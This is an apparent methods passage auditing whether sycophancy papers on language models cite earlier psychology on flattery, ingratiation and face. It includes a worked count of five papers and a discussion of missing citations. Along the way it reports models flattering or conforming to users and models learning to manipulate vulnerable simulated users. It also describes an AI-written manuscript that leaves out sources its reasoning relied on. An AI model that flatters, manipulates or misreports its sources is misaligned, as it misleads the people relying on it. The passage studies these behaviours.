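Five hand-picked papers can illustrate the method, but they can't give an estimate for the field. One coder checked every entry in each reference list against the four conditions for an on-topic reference, then read the sentences citing each work that met them. With only one coder, there is no kappa to report. The figures apply only to the version of each paper listed in the table below, because authors add and drop references when they revise.

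### A paper that passes one count and fails the other

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants for sycophancy and then asked whether the human ratings used in training reward it. Later papers often borrow their definitions and tests. Because the second half of the study examines which answers human raters prefer, research on how people respond to agreement is relevant to it.

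The 2023 preprint lists 44 works. Most are AI papers on language models, training methods or test questions. Another is a podcast about health fads, which supplied some of the misconceptions used in one experiment. Only three of the works were at least ten years old at the time (from 1983, 2000 and 2011), and all three are about statistical methods.

Two entries come from psychology or HCI journals. One is a 2020 article by Michael Chmielewski and Sarah Kucker on the quality of psychology data collected through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The other is a 2022 article by Rahul Pandey and colleagues on mistakes by people who label data for machine learning. Sharma and colleagues cite both in one sentence of their related-work section, where they say that human evaluators make mistakes because of limited time or cognitive biases. No older work on the list, including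 these two, is about flattery, ingratiation or agreeing to please someone.

This paper would therefore count as citing psychology and HCI if we counted by field, but as citing no earlier research on its subject if we counted by topic. Automatic field tags would probably also count it as citing psychology, because Chmielewski and Kucker's article appeared in *Social Psychological and Personality Science* and would almost certainly get a psychology tag. That tag alone would place the paper among the 25% of language-model papers that Jiang and colleagues found to cite psychology. The article by Pandey and colleagues might not get a psychology tag, because its title is about "stream processing systems" and machine learning.

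The sentence about mistakes also shows how much work it can take to check for misreported sources. Sharma and colleagues cite Chmielewski and Kucker for errors "due to limited time", but the article's title mentions only shifts in data quality. The article may well discuss time pressure, and a coder would have to open it to find out. Here the answer doesn't affect the score because the article is off topic.

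Sharma and colleagues took their concept of sycophancy from AI researchers. They use the word for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways, "following" Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay and a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They cite Cotra five times and credit her essay with the hypothesis they test, that training on human judgements produces answers that appeal to people but are flawed. If blog posts counted as earlier literature, the essay would easily reach level 3, the highest on the scale of use.

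Cotra's blog post explained the danger by describing human sycophants, so this paper did get an idea about people from it, but without the research on ingratiation. This is the reason to record citations of posts separately from the main count. Three of the five papers cite Cotra's post.

Searching the list for the surnames of ingratiation researchers would have given the wrong answer. "Jones" appears several times, but it is always Andy Jones, a co-author of several Anthropic papers. A researcher named Gordon published a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of ingratiation research in 1996, but the Gordon on this list is Aubrey Gordon, who co-hosts the podcast.

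### Two lists with no psychology

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, trained Google models on invented examples in which the truth of a claim doesn't depend on what the user thinks. The copy of the preprint used here has 55 references, none from psychology, HCI or media research. Apart from a ranking of universities, used to write fictional user biographies, all the references are to work on AI and the datasets behind it.

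The true total is probably 56. Wei and colleagues cite Cotra's essay in their introduction, but it is missing from the reference list that a program extracted from this copy of the PDF. The program may have dropped the entry, or Wei and colleagues may have left it out. If the missing work had been Fogg and Nass's experiment, the paper would have scored zero by mistake. Comparing the citations in the text with the entries in the list is therefore worthwhile, especially for a paper that seems to cite nothing relevant. In this case, neither the text nor the list contains any citations of psychology.

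One of their tests resembles Asch's conformity experiments. The model judges an absurd sum, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, first with no opinion from the user and then after a user claiming to be a mathematics professor has agreed with the sum. Citing Asch would have been relevant and might have interested readers. But Wei and colleagues were studying a fault in a model rather than how people behave, so they could reasonably leave him out.

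The omission is harder to excuse in a survey, because newcomers use surveys to find the literature. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Malmqvist, 2024) reviews the causes of sycophancy and possible remedies, and cites 19 sources. Eighteen date from 2023 or 2024, and the other is a 2020 GitHub list of papers. None comes from psychology, HCI or media research. Malmqvist describes the review as a technical survey, which partly explains the narrow range, but also makes claims about people, warning that users may place "undue trust" in what a model tells them and that trust may erode as they discover mistakes. Human-factors researchers have studied both problems for decades, but Malmqvist gives no source for either claim.

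Some of the team names and reference numbers in the survey also don't match, which a count of references can't detect. Malmqvist names a research team and gives a reference number in ten sentences, and in five of them the number leads to a different team's work. For example, Malmqvist credits "Wei et al." with a series of training environments that a model can exploit, but the number belongs to a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues. These mismatches don't affect the survey's score, because it cites no relevant psychology to misattribute, but they are a reason to check names against numbers before scoring how a paper uses its sources.

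### Two papers that cite older research

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, which compares the personal advice that models give with the advice that people give. (The paper later took the benchmark's name as its title, and this count uses the first version, from May 2025.) It has 72 references, and about 19 come from psychology, HCI or communication research. They fall into three groups:

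- Five are about "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others, and about politeness, which protects it. They include Erving Goffman's 1955 essay on face and Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 book on politeness.
- Four are studies of chatbots, such as a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT's advice with that of newspaper columnists. They fail the condition that excludes research on large language models.
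- The other ten are older works on related matters, including the self-concept, moral judgement, and the effects of giving and receiving advice.

The five works on face count as on topic because Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. The decision is debatable because the topic rule doesn't mention face. Discipline is also a problem, because Goffman was a sociologist and Brown and Levinson's book belongs mainly to linguistics. A coder who applied the rule to the letter would list those two as near misses, which would be a mistake because the paper's theory rests on them.

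The use is level 3. Brown and Levinson distinguish positive face, the wish to be approved of, from negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. Cheng and colleagues divided their five measures between the two. Emotional validation and moral endorsement protect positive face. Indirect language, indirect suggestions for action, and accepting the user's framing of the question protect negative face. Without the sentences about Goffman and about Brown and Levinson, a reader wouldn't know why the benchmark measures these five things together.

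A strict coder might still put a question mark in the column for misreported sources. Cheng and colleagues first define negative face as the desire for autonomy, as Brown and Levinson do, but later describe protecting it as avoiding anything that would challenge a person's self-image. Brown and Levinson treat contradicting someone mainly as a threat to positive face, so accepting a user's mistaken framing may belong under positive face instead. This would change the labels on some results but not the finding that models protect users' face more than people do.

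The ten works on related matters have less influence. For example, Cheng and colleagues cite two studies of moral credentials to suggest that undeserved approval might make people feel free to behave badly, but they leave testing this to future research. Proposals for future work don't reach level 3. Three of the ten works, on how advisers affect the people they advise, would be on topic for a paper about reliance but narrowly miss being on topic here.

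*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), the fifth paper, contrasts with the first four. It separates sycophancy from reasonable changes of mind. When a user gives an opinion, a model might move towards it because the opinion is evidence, or because it comes from the user. Atwell and colleagues compare how far a model's stated probability moves when the user holds the belief and when a third party holds it. The count uses a 2026 revision, which has 42 references.

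Six references come from psychology or HCI. Four of them, including Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, are about how people's judgements depart from the rules of probability. The HCI paper is about deletion debates on Wikipedia. Only the sixth is on topic. Atwell and colleagues use it to divide ingratiation into three forms: flattery, conforming to someone's opinions, and changing how one presents oneself. They say that research on language models mostly studies opinion conformity, and choose to study it too.

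The paper credits the three forms to "Ingratiation: A Social Psychological Analysis" by Eugene Burnstein, dated 1966, with no journal or publisher. Edward Jones wrote the book with that title, published in 1964. Burnstein probably reviewed it, and the entry seems to list the reviewer as the author. A search for Jones in the reference list would find nothing, while a search for the title would match the right book by luck. A database might not match the entry to any work at all. The reference counts as on topic whether it means the book or the review, but an automatic search could easily have given this paper a zero.

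In this count, the reference narrowly reaches level 3, but a second coder could defend a 2. Atwell and colleagues use the three forms to define sycophancy and to say which kind they study, and they repeat the forms in the methods section without the citation. But nothing else in their experiment depends on ingratiation research, and they would probably have studied opinion conformity without it, as most earlier AI papers did.

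A team that cites one relevant work may still have missed the most useful one. The comparison between a user and a third party closely resembles the distinction psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955 between accepting other people's answers as evidence and going along with them to win approval. Atwell and colleagues write about "informational and social influence" but don't cite Deutsch and Gerard.

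### The totals and what they depend on

The table gives the results for all five papers. The last column shows the highest level that any on-topic reference reaches, where 1 is a passing mention, 2 is a correct description and 3 is use of the cited work.

| Paper | Version counted | References | From psychology, HCI or media research | On topic | Highest level of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2023 preprint | 55 | 0 | 0 | None |
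| Sharma and colleagues | 2023 preprint | 44 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Malmqvist | 2024 preprint | 19 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | First version, May 2025 | 72 | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| Atwell and colleagues | 2026 revision | 42 | 6 | 1 | 3 (arguably 2) |
| All five | | 232 | 27 | 6 | |

Of the 232 references, 27 (about 12%) come from psychology, HCI or media research, but only 6 (under 3%) are on topic. Cheng and colleagues account for 19 of the 27 and 5 of the 6, so these pooled figures mostly describe one paper. The share of papers that cite at least one on-topic work is a better summary, because each paper counts once however long its reference list is.

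That share depends on the test:

| Test | Papers that pass |
|---|---|
| Cites any psychology, HCI or media research | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Cites earlier research on flattery, ingratiation, conformity or face | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Cites earlier research on flattery or ingratiation specifically | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The difference between 60% and 40% comes from Sharma and colleagues' two references on rater errors. The difference between 40% and 20% comes from accepting research on face. A critic and a defender of AI safety research could each accurately quote a different row. The percentages are also very uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 of 5 runs from about 12% to 77%, and even that assumes a random sample.

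The near misses don't change these rates, because both papers that cite them already pass the second test and none of the near misses is about flattery or ingratiation. They are the three works on advice and two papers that Atwell and colleagues cite on motivated reasoning and on how people judge evidence that conflicts with their beliefs.

An automatic count by field could instead miss the two works that matter most to Cheng and colleagues' paper, Goffman's essay and Brown and Levinson's book. Semantic Scholar has fields for sociology and linguistics, so its classifier might not tag either work as psychology. The count would still include the works on the self-concept, which matter less. Cheng and colleagues also report Fleiss's and Cohen's agreement statistics without citing either paper, so those papers don't inflate their figure. Atwell and colleagues cite a 1990 article on the quirks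 of kappa, but this count excludes it because it appeared in a journal of clinical epidemiology.

Counting old references doesn't work as a substitute either. Sharma and colleagues cite three works at least ten years old, all about statistics. Wei and colleagues also cite three, all sources of language data. Malmqvist cites nothing older than 2020. Cheng and colleagues cite 11 works that old and Atwell and colleagues cite eight, if both papers are dated 2025. These two papers have the most old references and are also the two that pass the topic test, but only one of Atwell and colleagues' eight is about ingratiation. The others include Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics and a 2002 method for adjusting a classifier.

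None of the five papers cites Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants*, an earlier HCI experiment on flattery by computers, or Reeves and Nass's *The Media Equation*. The omission is most surprising in the paper by Cheng and colleagues, which draws on a lot of research about people, including older work in sociology and linguistics, and acknowledges that the word "sycophancy" treats a model as if it were human. Atwell and colleagues draw on social psychology but also omit the experiment.

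The results also depend on who counts as a safety researcher. If a paper's affiliations or acknowledgements must show a clear tie to a safety organisation or funder, only Sharma and colleagues' paper certainly qualifies. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and the acknowledgements list funding from Open Philanthropy and from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Under that rule the rate would be 0 of 1. Counting Google DeepMind as a safety organisation would add Wei and colleagues' paper and make the rate 0 of 2. The two papers that pass the topic test came from university teams, who may not consider themselves part of the safety community.

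### Whether citation has increased since 2024

The three papers from 2023 and 2024 cite no relevant older research, and the two first posted in 2025 do. A 2026 paper seems to continue the pattern. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, argue that sycophancy in language models comes in three kinds: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. In their introduction alone they cite ten works of psychology, and six of those are on topic:

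- Jones's 1964 book and Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis, both on ingratiation
- Asch's 1956 report on conformity
- Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 study
- a 1990 review of impression management by Mark Leary and Robin Kowalski
- a 2004 review of conformity and compliance by Robert Cialdini and Noah Goldstein

Those are minimum figures, so the paper is not in the table. A citation in the introduction can show that a paper passes the topic test, but counting all its citations requires the complete reference list.

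Jain and colleagues rely on the older work more than Atwell and colleagues do. They cite it for the point that people who agree for different reasons can behave in much the same way, then ask whether a model's internal activity differs between the three kinds even when its answers look alike. Their hypothesis therefore rests on the psychology, which is level 3. They say that psychologists don't recognise this three-part division as an established classification, and that they aren't claiming the same mechanisms operate in models. They define the kinds by combinations of traits from HEXACO, but HEXACO is a model of personality and doesn't count as on topic.

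With Jain and colleagues included, none of the three papers up to 2024 cites relevant older research, and all three later papers do. If the order of the six papers were random, the three that cite it would be the latest three only 1 time in 20. Some readers might take that as statistically significant evidence that such citations have become more common.

This count doesn't show that recent papers are more likely to cite earlier research. It included the papers by Atwell and colleagues and Jain and colleagues because they discuss ingratiation, which made them likely to cite Jones. Of the recent papers, only Cheng and colleagues' was chosen for its prominence, and one paper can't show a trend. The 2026 questionnaire by Rehani and colleagues is also a counterexample, since it cites a single study of flattery and would only just pass the topic test.

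A real rise could also come from a change of subject. Wei and colleagues and most of the earlier researchers asked whether a model would endorse a false statement. Cheng and colleagues reviewed nine earlier works that treated sycophancy as agreement with a user's stated beliefs or preferences. They objected that this ignores personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. Once researchers began asking how a model protects a person's self-image, they needed a theory of self-image, which social scientists already had. If so, papers on models that abandon correct sums might cite as little psychology in 2026 as they did in 2023, while the rate for the whole topic rose because more papers studied advice and praise. The coder should therefore compare papers about the same behaviour from different years.

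Direct citation of older research might even fall while its ideas spread. Researchers who use the idea of face can now cite Cheng and colleagues without reading Goffman, so recording second-hand citations would be especially useful for later papers.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) would be an interesting paper to include in the next round of counting. It studies the stage of training at which models begin to give way to users, and it varies who makes a false claim, how reliable that source is said to be, and how strongly the source makes the claim. Persuasion researchers have varied the same three things in experiments on people. The topic rule assigns persuasion research to papers on manipulation, so a reference to it here would count only as a near miss. That seems too strict for a design like this one, but a coder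 who includes the paper should probably change the rule first and apply the change to every other paper.

Detecting a trend would take many more papers. If the true rate rose from 20% before 2025 to 40% afterwards, a coder would need about 80 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Ye and colleagues' whole review has 70 papers, so someone who coded all of them could easily miss a rise of that size.

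### Papers on reliance and manipulation

The table contains only sycophancy papers, so it can't show whether papers on reliance or manipulation acknowledge earlier research better. There are some hints that reliance papers do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* examines how earlier researchers measured overreliance, identifies three gaps in their methods, and uses those methods as the starting point for new ones. That is at least level 2 and probably level 3. None of the three early sycophancy papers does anything similar.

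Part of the reason may be vocabulary. Human-factors researchers already wrote about "reliance" and "trust" in automation, so an AI researcher who searches for those words finds the older work. A search for "sycophancy" mostly returns other AI papers, and a researcher has to think of "ingratiation" or "flattery" to find Jones or Fogg and Nass. A coder could test this guess by checking whether sycophancy papers that use the word "ingratiation" are more likely to cite older research. Atwell et al. and Jain et al. use the word, while Sharma et al. and Wei et al. don't.

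Who writes a paper may matter as much as its topic. Lujain Ibrahim, of the University of Oxford, is the first author of the overreliance paper and a co-author of Cheng and colleagues' paper, which cites the most psychology of any in the table. A researcher who knows the older work takes it from one subject to the next. If a few such people write many of the papers in a sample, an apparent difference between topics may be a difference between teams.

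*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the literature on manipulation by AI systems as limited. That claim is only about AI systems, so a coder shouldn't take it as ignorance of older research. The paper draws on existing work to describe manipulation along four dimensions: the system's incentives, its intent, the harm done, and how covert the influence is. A coder would have to check how much of that work comes from psychology or media research and how much from philosophy, law or computer science.

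The paper has at least 165 numbered references, more than twice as many as any paper in the table. That length alone would give it an advantage on a yes-or-no test, so comparing on-topic works per 100 references is fairer. Cheng and colleagues cite about seven per 100, and Atwell and colleagues about two.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total. The study had no human participants, so in one sense it resembles Wei and colleagues' study of a fault in a model. But the simulation is realistic only if people are vulnerable in the same way as the simulated users, and psychologists have studied who is easily persuaded and by what. This paper therefore has more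 reason to cite them than a paper about wrong sums does. The coder should record that reason before looking at the reference list, so that the citations don't influence the judgement.

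## What a missing citation can and cannot show

None of the five papers in the worked count cites Fogg and Nass's experiment on flattering computers. The researchers may still have known about it, because authors leave out older work for several reasons, and a reference list looks the same whichever one applies. The table gives five common reasons and the evidence that would point to each.

| Why the work is missing | Evidence that would support this |
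|---|---|
| The authors didn't know it | They say so when asked, none of them cites it in any other paper, or they present as new something it had already tested |
| They knew it and judged it irrelevant | One of them cites it elsewhere, an earlier draft cites it, or a reply to reviewers explains the omission |
| They took the idea from a later review | The paper cites a review that describes the older work |
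| They left it out for space | A longer version, such as a preprint or appendix, cites it |
| The idea is so familiar that nobody cites its source | Textbooks in the authors' own field teach it without a citation, and specialists there could still name the source |

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert Merton described "obliteration by incorporation", in which scholars absorb an idea, method or finding into their shared knowledge and stop naming its source. He argued that the source often isn't really unacknowledged, because knowledgeable colleagues can see where the idea came from.

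Cheng and colleagues use agreement statistics without citing Fleiss or Cohen. Nobody would call that neglect; it is a clear case of obliteration, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Research on flattery fits much less well, because a machine-learning reviewer who reads that models conform to users' opinions is unlikely to think of Edward Jones. Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust is a better candidate, since papers on reliance now use it as ordinary vocabulary. Claims of obliteration need checking, though. Merton suggested that it explained the lack of attention to his early work on focus groups, but the citations better fit a pattern in which researchers overlook a source for decades and then return to it.

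The topic rule already deals with most papers that rely on a later review, because a review by psychologists counts as earlier literature. A paper that cites Lee and See but none of the studies they discuss still counts as citing earlier research. The count misses indirect reliance on earlier research only when it comes through another AI paper.

Lack of space is a weak reason for omitting a single reference. Many machine-learning conferences exclude references from the page limit, and Sharma and colleagues had room to cite a podcast about health fads. Space is a better reason in journals that cap the number of references. In a survey of 213 editorial board members at 23 psychology journals, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cite the Good Cite*, some thought that abolishing such caps would improve citing, while others wanted to limit authors to a few dozen references.

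That leaves two explanations, that the authors did not know the work or that they judged it irrelevant, and these are the hardest to tell apart from outside. It is simplest to ask them. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) used a questionnaire that a coder could adapt. It asked authors how and when they, or the co-author who added a reference, first learned of it, and how much it influenced the paper. One possible answer was that the paper would have been very similar without it. A coder could ask instead about works the authors did not cite, and include a few invented titles to see how many people claim to know works that do not exist.

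Researchers' answers about whether they knew the earlier work would still need careful reading. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observed that few scientists stay calm on learning that their best work is "only" a rediscovery. He added, as a rule of thumb, that if a biography says its subject cared little about being first, a fight over priority will probably turn up a few pages later.

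### Why rediscovery is normal

Authors who didn't know an older study weren't necessarily careless. Merton pointed out that scientists have independently made similar discoveries thousands of times. He called these "multiples", including cases where someone unknowingly repeats a discovery made years before. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. In 1961 he had gone further and called all scientific discoveries "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have a single discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

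Researchers could easily have discovered sycophancy independently. Once companies had trained chatbots on human ratings, any researcher with access to one could see it agree too readily, and checking whether it would accept a false sum was an obvious next step. Wei and colleagues could have thought of that test without reading Asch.

Publishing a finding doesn't prevent others from repeating it. Merton wrote that the signals from a discovery can get lost in the noise of the scientific information system, so somebody has to send them again. The theory of multiples, which holds that different people often make the same discovery independently, is itself an example. Merton listed Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among the many people who had already noticed this, and complained that the idea seemed "permanently condemned to repetition without extension".

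That complaint is about failing to build on earlier work, because Merton didn't regard repetition as waste. An independent repeat helps confirm a finding and gives it another chance of being noticed. If a team that had never read Fogg and Nass found that people warm to a chatbot's empty praise, its result would in one respect confirm their finding better than a deliberate copy of their experiment would, because the team couldn't have inherited the experiment's mistakes. But Merton added that people sometimes make the same error independently.

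He acknowledged a weakness in the theory. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed, so it is hard to say when a discovery was inevitable. His own list had 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the theory on more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that later authors cite instead of the older work those papers built on, and kept the 12,564 that also had at least 100 citations. When several of these papers had displaced the same older work, the team counted them as a multiple.

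Multiples turned out to be common, as Merton had argued, but his mathematical model didn't fit. He had used a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate and makes large groups of co-discoverers very rare. Both the data and Merton's own list had more large groups than this distribution predicts.

This test has little bearing on whether AI researchers rediscovered psychology. It finds multiples through a source that the papers share, so it can't detect two fields reaching the same result with no references in common. One of its main examples, which treats Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on the structure of DNA as an independent counterpart of James Watson and Francis Crick's, is also doubtful. Watson and Crick had learned of some of Franklin's unpublished X-ray results before they finished their model, and they acknowledged in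 general terms at the end of their paper that such results had stimulated them. Two papers can therefore look like a multiple even when one team drew substantially on the other's work.

### A case where the reasoning is visible

A coder normally sees only the finished paper, but for some recent AI-generated mathematics, a coder can also see part of the work behind it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of problems, and for some of them it also released a summary of the model's reasoning. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) compares the methods used in 38 of these families with earlier research.

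One manuscript concerns the relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe a cloud of fast-moving charged particles and the electric and magnetic fields around them. Its stated result is that solutions that start out smooth stay smooth for all time. A central step bounds the total push a particle receives over a short interval, rather than the force at each moment. Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim had used a related idea in 2025. The reasoning summary cites them six times, but the finished paper never does. Similarly, the reasoning summary for a manuscript on the Mézard–Parisi formula, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, names two earlier pairs of researchers whom the paper omits.

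Xie groups these cases under "rediscovery without citation", but a system that refers to a source six times while working on a problem hasn't rediscovered what the source contains. The label may suit other manuscripts in the group, such as a proof about the speed of matrix multiplication that follows a 2026 template by Josh Alman and Baitian Li without citing it. Xie reports no mention of that template in the model's reasoning, so the system may or may not have known it. Anyone who had only the finished papers would have scored all these cases the same way.

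Ignorance of the earlier work doesn't explain the missing citation in the Vlasov–Maxwell case, but we can't tell which other reason does. The model may have considered Cheverry and Ibrahim's method and decided that its own was different enough not to need the citation. Xie does class the manuscript's way of using the idea as new. Lack of space is an unlikely reason, since some manuscripts in the release run to 170 pages or more.

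A separate AI reading of each family produced the comparisons with earlier work, and Xie calls the verdicts on novelty provisional. The reasoning record is abridged, and a count of six citations doesn't show what the model used them for. We also can't generalize much from how often a language model drops its sources to how often people do.

### What researchers say holds them back

Nobody seems to have asked safety researchers why they don't cite psychology. In a 2026 study, Bo and colleagues asked the related question of what stops researchers in AI safety and ethics from doing research on people. They recruited mainly from attendees of that year's conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and also through social media and Google Scholar. Of the 93 survey respondents, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked in governance and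 10 worked on ethical and philosophical questions. About 71% were in academia, and 91% lived in North America or Europe. Seventeen people also gave interviews.

Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time had the highest average (2.6), followed by funding (2.3), access to participants (1.8) and a lack of collaborators (1.7). These ratings differed little between disciplines, but uncertainty about methods averaged 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among those who study AI's social setting. One interviewee couldn't run a planned study, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

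Most obstacles to running experiments can't explain a missing citation, because reading Fogg and Nass takes an afternoon and needs no grant, participants or ethics approval. Lack of time and unfamiliar methods could discourage people from reading as well as from running experiments, although the study didn't cover reading.

One interviewee, a technical researcher, suspected some prejudice in the AI safety community, which they said thinks that a lot of good research hasn't come from traditional academia. Another said it was hard to connect experts on human-centred AI with people who wanted to learn from them. Prejudice would lead researchers to ignore work they could easily find, while a lack of contacts would keep them from hearing about it. These remarks come from two people, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were probably more sympathetic than average to research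 on people.

Researchers who run "uplift" studies, which are trials of how much AI improves people's performance at a task, have trouble making the tasks realistic. Bo and colleagues also say that these researchers rarely engage with HCI and social science research on this problem. They give no count to support this, but they recommend citation audits in systematic reviews to show whose work researchers do and don't build on.

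### Citations without influence

A citation doesn't always show that the cited work influenced the author. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) distinguishes substantive citations, where the work did influence the author, from rhetorical ones, which are included to persuade readers. An author can cite a work rhetorically without reading it closely, or perhaps at all. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on why people cite, describes authors adding references to show that they know the main literature of their field.

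Reviewers can also prompt citations to work that didn't influence a study. Suppose a safety team submits a paper on flattering chatbots, and a reviewer asks why it doesn't mention Fogg and Nass. The team adds a sentence to the related-work section. A coder would rightly record an acknowledgement, but the 1997 experiment can't have influenced a study that was already finished. Usually the new sentence will be a passing mention and score 1. If the team rewrites the introduction so that the hypothesis appears to follow from Fogg and Nass, the paper will score 3, and readers won't be able to tell from the final text that the citation came after the study.

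Comparing versions of a paper can reveal whether a citation was added later. The latest version is the fair one for judging whether a paper acknowledges older work, but the earliest public version is better for judging whether that work shaped it. The worked count used a 2026 revision of Atwell and colleagues' paper, so it can't show whether the paper's one reference on ingratiation was in the first version.

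Late additions could also distort the comparison with HCI papers. An HCI reviewer is more likely than a machine-learning reviewer to know Fogg and Nass and ask for citations to them, so part of any gap between the two groups would come from what reviewers know. Comparing first preprints from both groups would remove some of this effect, though authors who expect an HCI reviewer may add those citations before submitting.

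Surveys of authors suggest that cited works seldom have a major influence on the research that cites them. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) asked thousands of authors about works they had cited. Excluding self-citations, 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence on the research. The chance of a major influence was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. A famous paper such as Lee and See's is therefore more likely than an obscure one to have had a major influence on a paper that cites it, but usually it has not.

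Famous works also get cited for poor reasons. The Association for Psychological Science article notes that Google Scholar takes citation counts into account when it ranks search results, so an author who needs one reference on flattery and picks the top result will tend to cite an already popular work. The article also quotes an estimate that one in ten citations in psychology completely mischaracterises the cited study. Psychologists' citations of their own literature are therefore an imperfect standard for judging AI researchers' citations.

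### Is citation too noisy to measure a debt?

Researchers can use earlier work without citing it and cite work that did not influence them, so some doubt that reference lists can measure influence at all. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, looked for influences in the content of articles on biogeography, the study of where species live. They found that the articles left most of the influence uncited and made extensive use of works that hardly anyone cites. Roytburg and Miller gave a similar reason for measuring co-authorship instead of citations.

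*Societal citations undermine the function of the science reward system* (Li, Zeng and Fan, 2025) compared citations between research papers with purely logical links between mathematical theorems. The logical network came from a library of computer-checked proofs and had 466,480 links, each connecting a theorem to an earlier result that its proof uses. Papers formed far more triangles, in which a paper cites two works and one of those cites the other. This suggests that researchers pick up references from the papers they have already cited. In a simulation that reproduced the citations between mathematics papers, about 61% of the links were of this "societal" kind.

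That percentage depends on the model's assumption that every reference picked up through another paper is societal, but following a reference and learning from it is an ordinary way to do research. The biogeography result is harder to dismiss. If most influences on an article go uncited, a missing citation of Fogg and Nass is weak evidence that their work didn't influence a particular paper.

A comparison between groups is less vulnerable. Suppose that earlier research on flattery influenced 50% of HCI papers and 20% of safety papers. Authors in both groups cite it 60% of the time when it influenced them and 10% of the time when it didn't. The observed rates would be:

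HCI: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 35%

Safety: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 20%

The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 15 because the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two citing rates, here 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If both groups have the same citing habits, noise can hide a difference in influence but can't create one, apart from chance variation, which a confidence interval covers. A consistent gap between comparable groups therefore still needs an explanation.

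Different citation habits could explain the gap. Suppose the older research influenced 50% of the safety papers too, but only 30% of the influenced papers cite it, along with 5% of the others. The observed rate would be 17.5%, half the HCI rate, with no difference in influence. Fast growth could produce such a habit in AI because it makes reference lists more recent.

A coder could check this by listing the training methods and datasets that each safety paper uses and recording how many of them it cites. If safety authors cite this work from their own field as reliably as HCI authors cite their own tools, general carelessness about references wouldn't explain the gap. A habit of citing only one's own field still could, but that habit is part of what a study of acknowledgement is measuring. The noise objection is much stronger against the claim that safety researchers learned nothing from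 psychology than against the claim that they don't acknowledge it.

### Whether reading the older work would have mattered

Even a perfect count couldn't show whether reading the older work would have changed what researchers built, because a reference list doesn't record what they would have done with knowledge they didn't have. Authors can guess how a paper would have turned out without a work they cited, but they have much less basis for guessing how a work they never read would have changed it.

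The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how uncertain such guesses are. An engineer who knew Fogg and Nass's finding about empty praise might have asked whether users' ratings reliably measured answer quality. But the experiment doesn't show how to train a model that people like and that tells them when they are wrong, and a company under pressure to release the update might have done so anyway.

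## Checking whether an old finding was repeated, renamed or missed

A reference list can show that a paper leaves out Fogg and Nass's experiment, but not whether Fogg and Nass had already found what the paper reports. Checking that requires comparing the findings themselves, which takes longer than counting references and leaves more room for disagreement. A claim that a paper rediscovered an old finding depends on this comparison, because a paper with no old references may report something new, and one with dozens may still repeat an earlier result.

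### Five steps

1. Write the new finding as one plain sentence that says who did what, how the researchers measured it and what they compared it with. Leave out words that only the new field uses. A search of psychology journals for "language-model sycophancy" won't get far, but "people rate a speaker more highly when the speaker agrees with them" might.
2. Find candidate results in the earlier literature. The older terms in the topic rule are a good start, and so are the reference lists of review articles.
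3. Match the definitions, to check that the older researchers were studying the same behaviour.
4. Match the measures and populations. Who took part, what did they do or rate, and what did the comparison group receive?
5. Compare the results and choose a verdict.

| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Definitions, measures and populations match closely, and the results agree | People like a computer more after it praises them at random |
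| Renamed | Definitions match, but the names differ | A team studies the same effect and names it "affirmation bias" |
| Extended | Definitions match, and the new study adds a population, a measure or a condition | Random praise from a chatbot still works after a month of daily use |
| Contradicted | Definitions and designs match, and the results disagree | Random praise makes people like a computer less |
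| Unrelated | The behaviours or measures differ too much for one result to bear on the other | A model drops a correct sum when a user objects |

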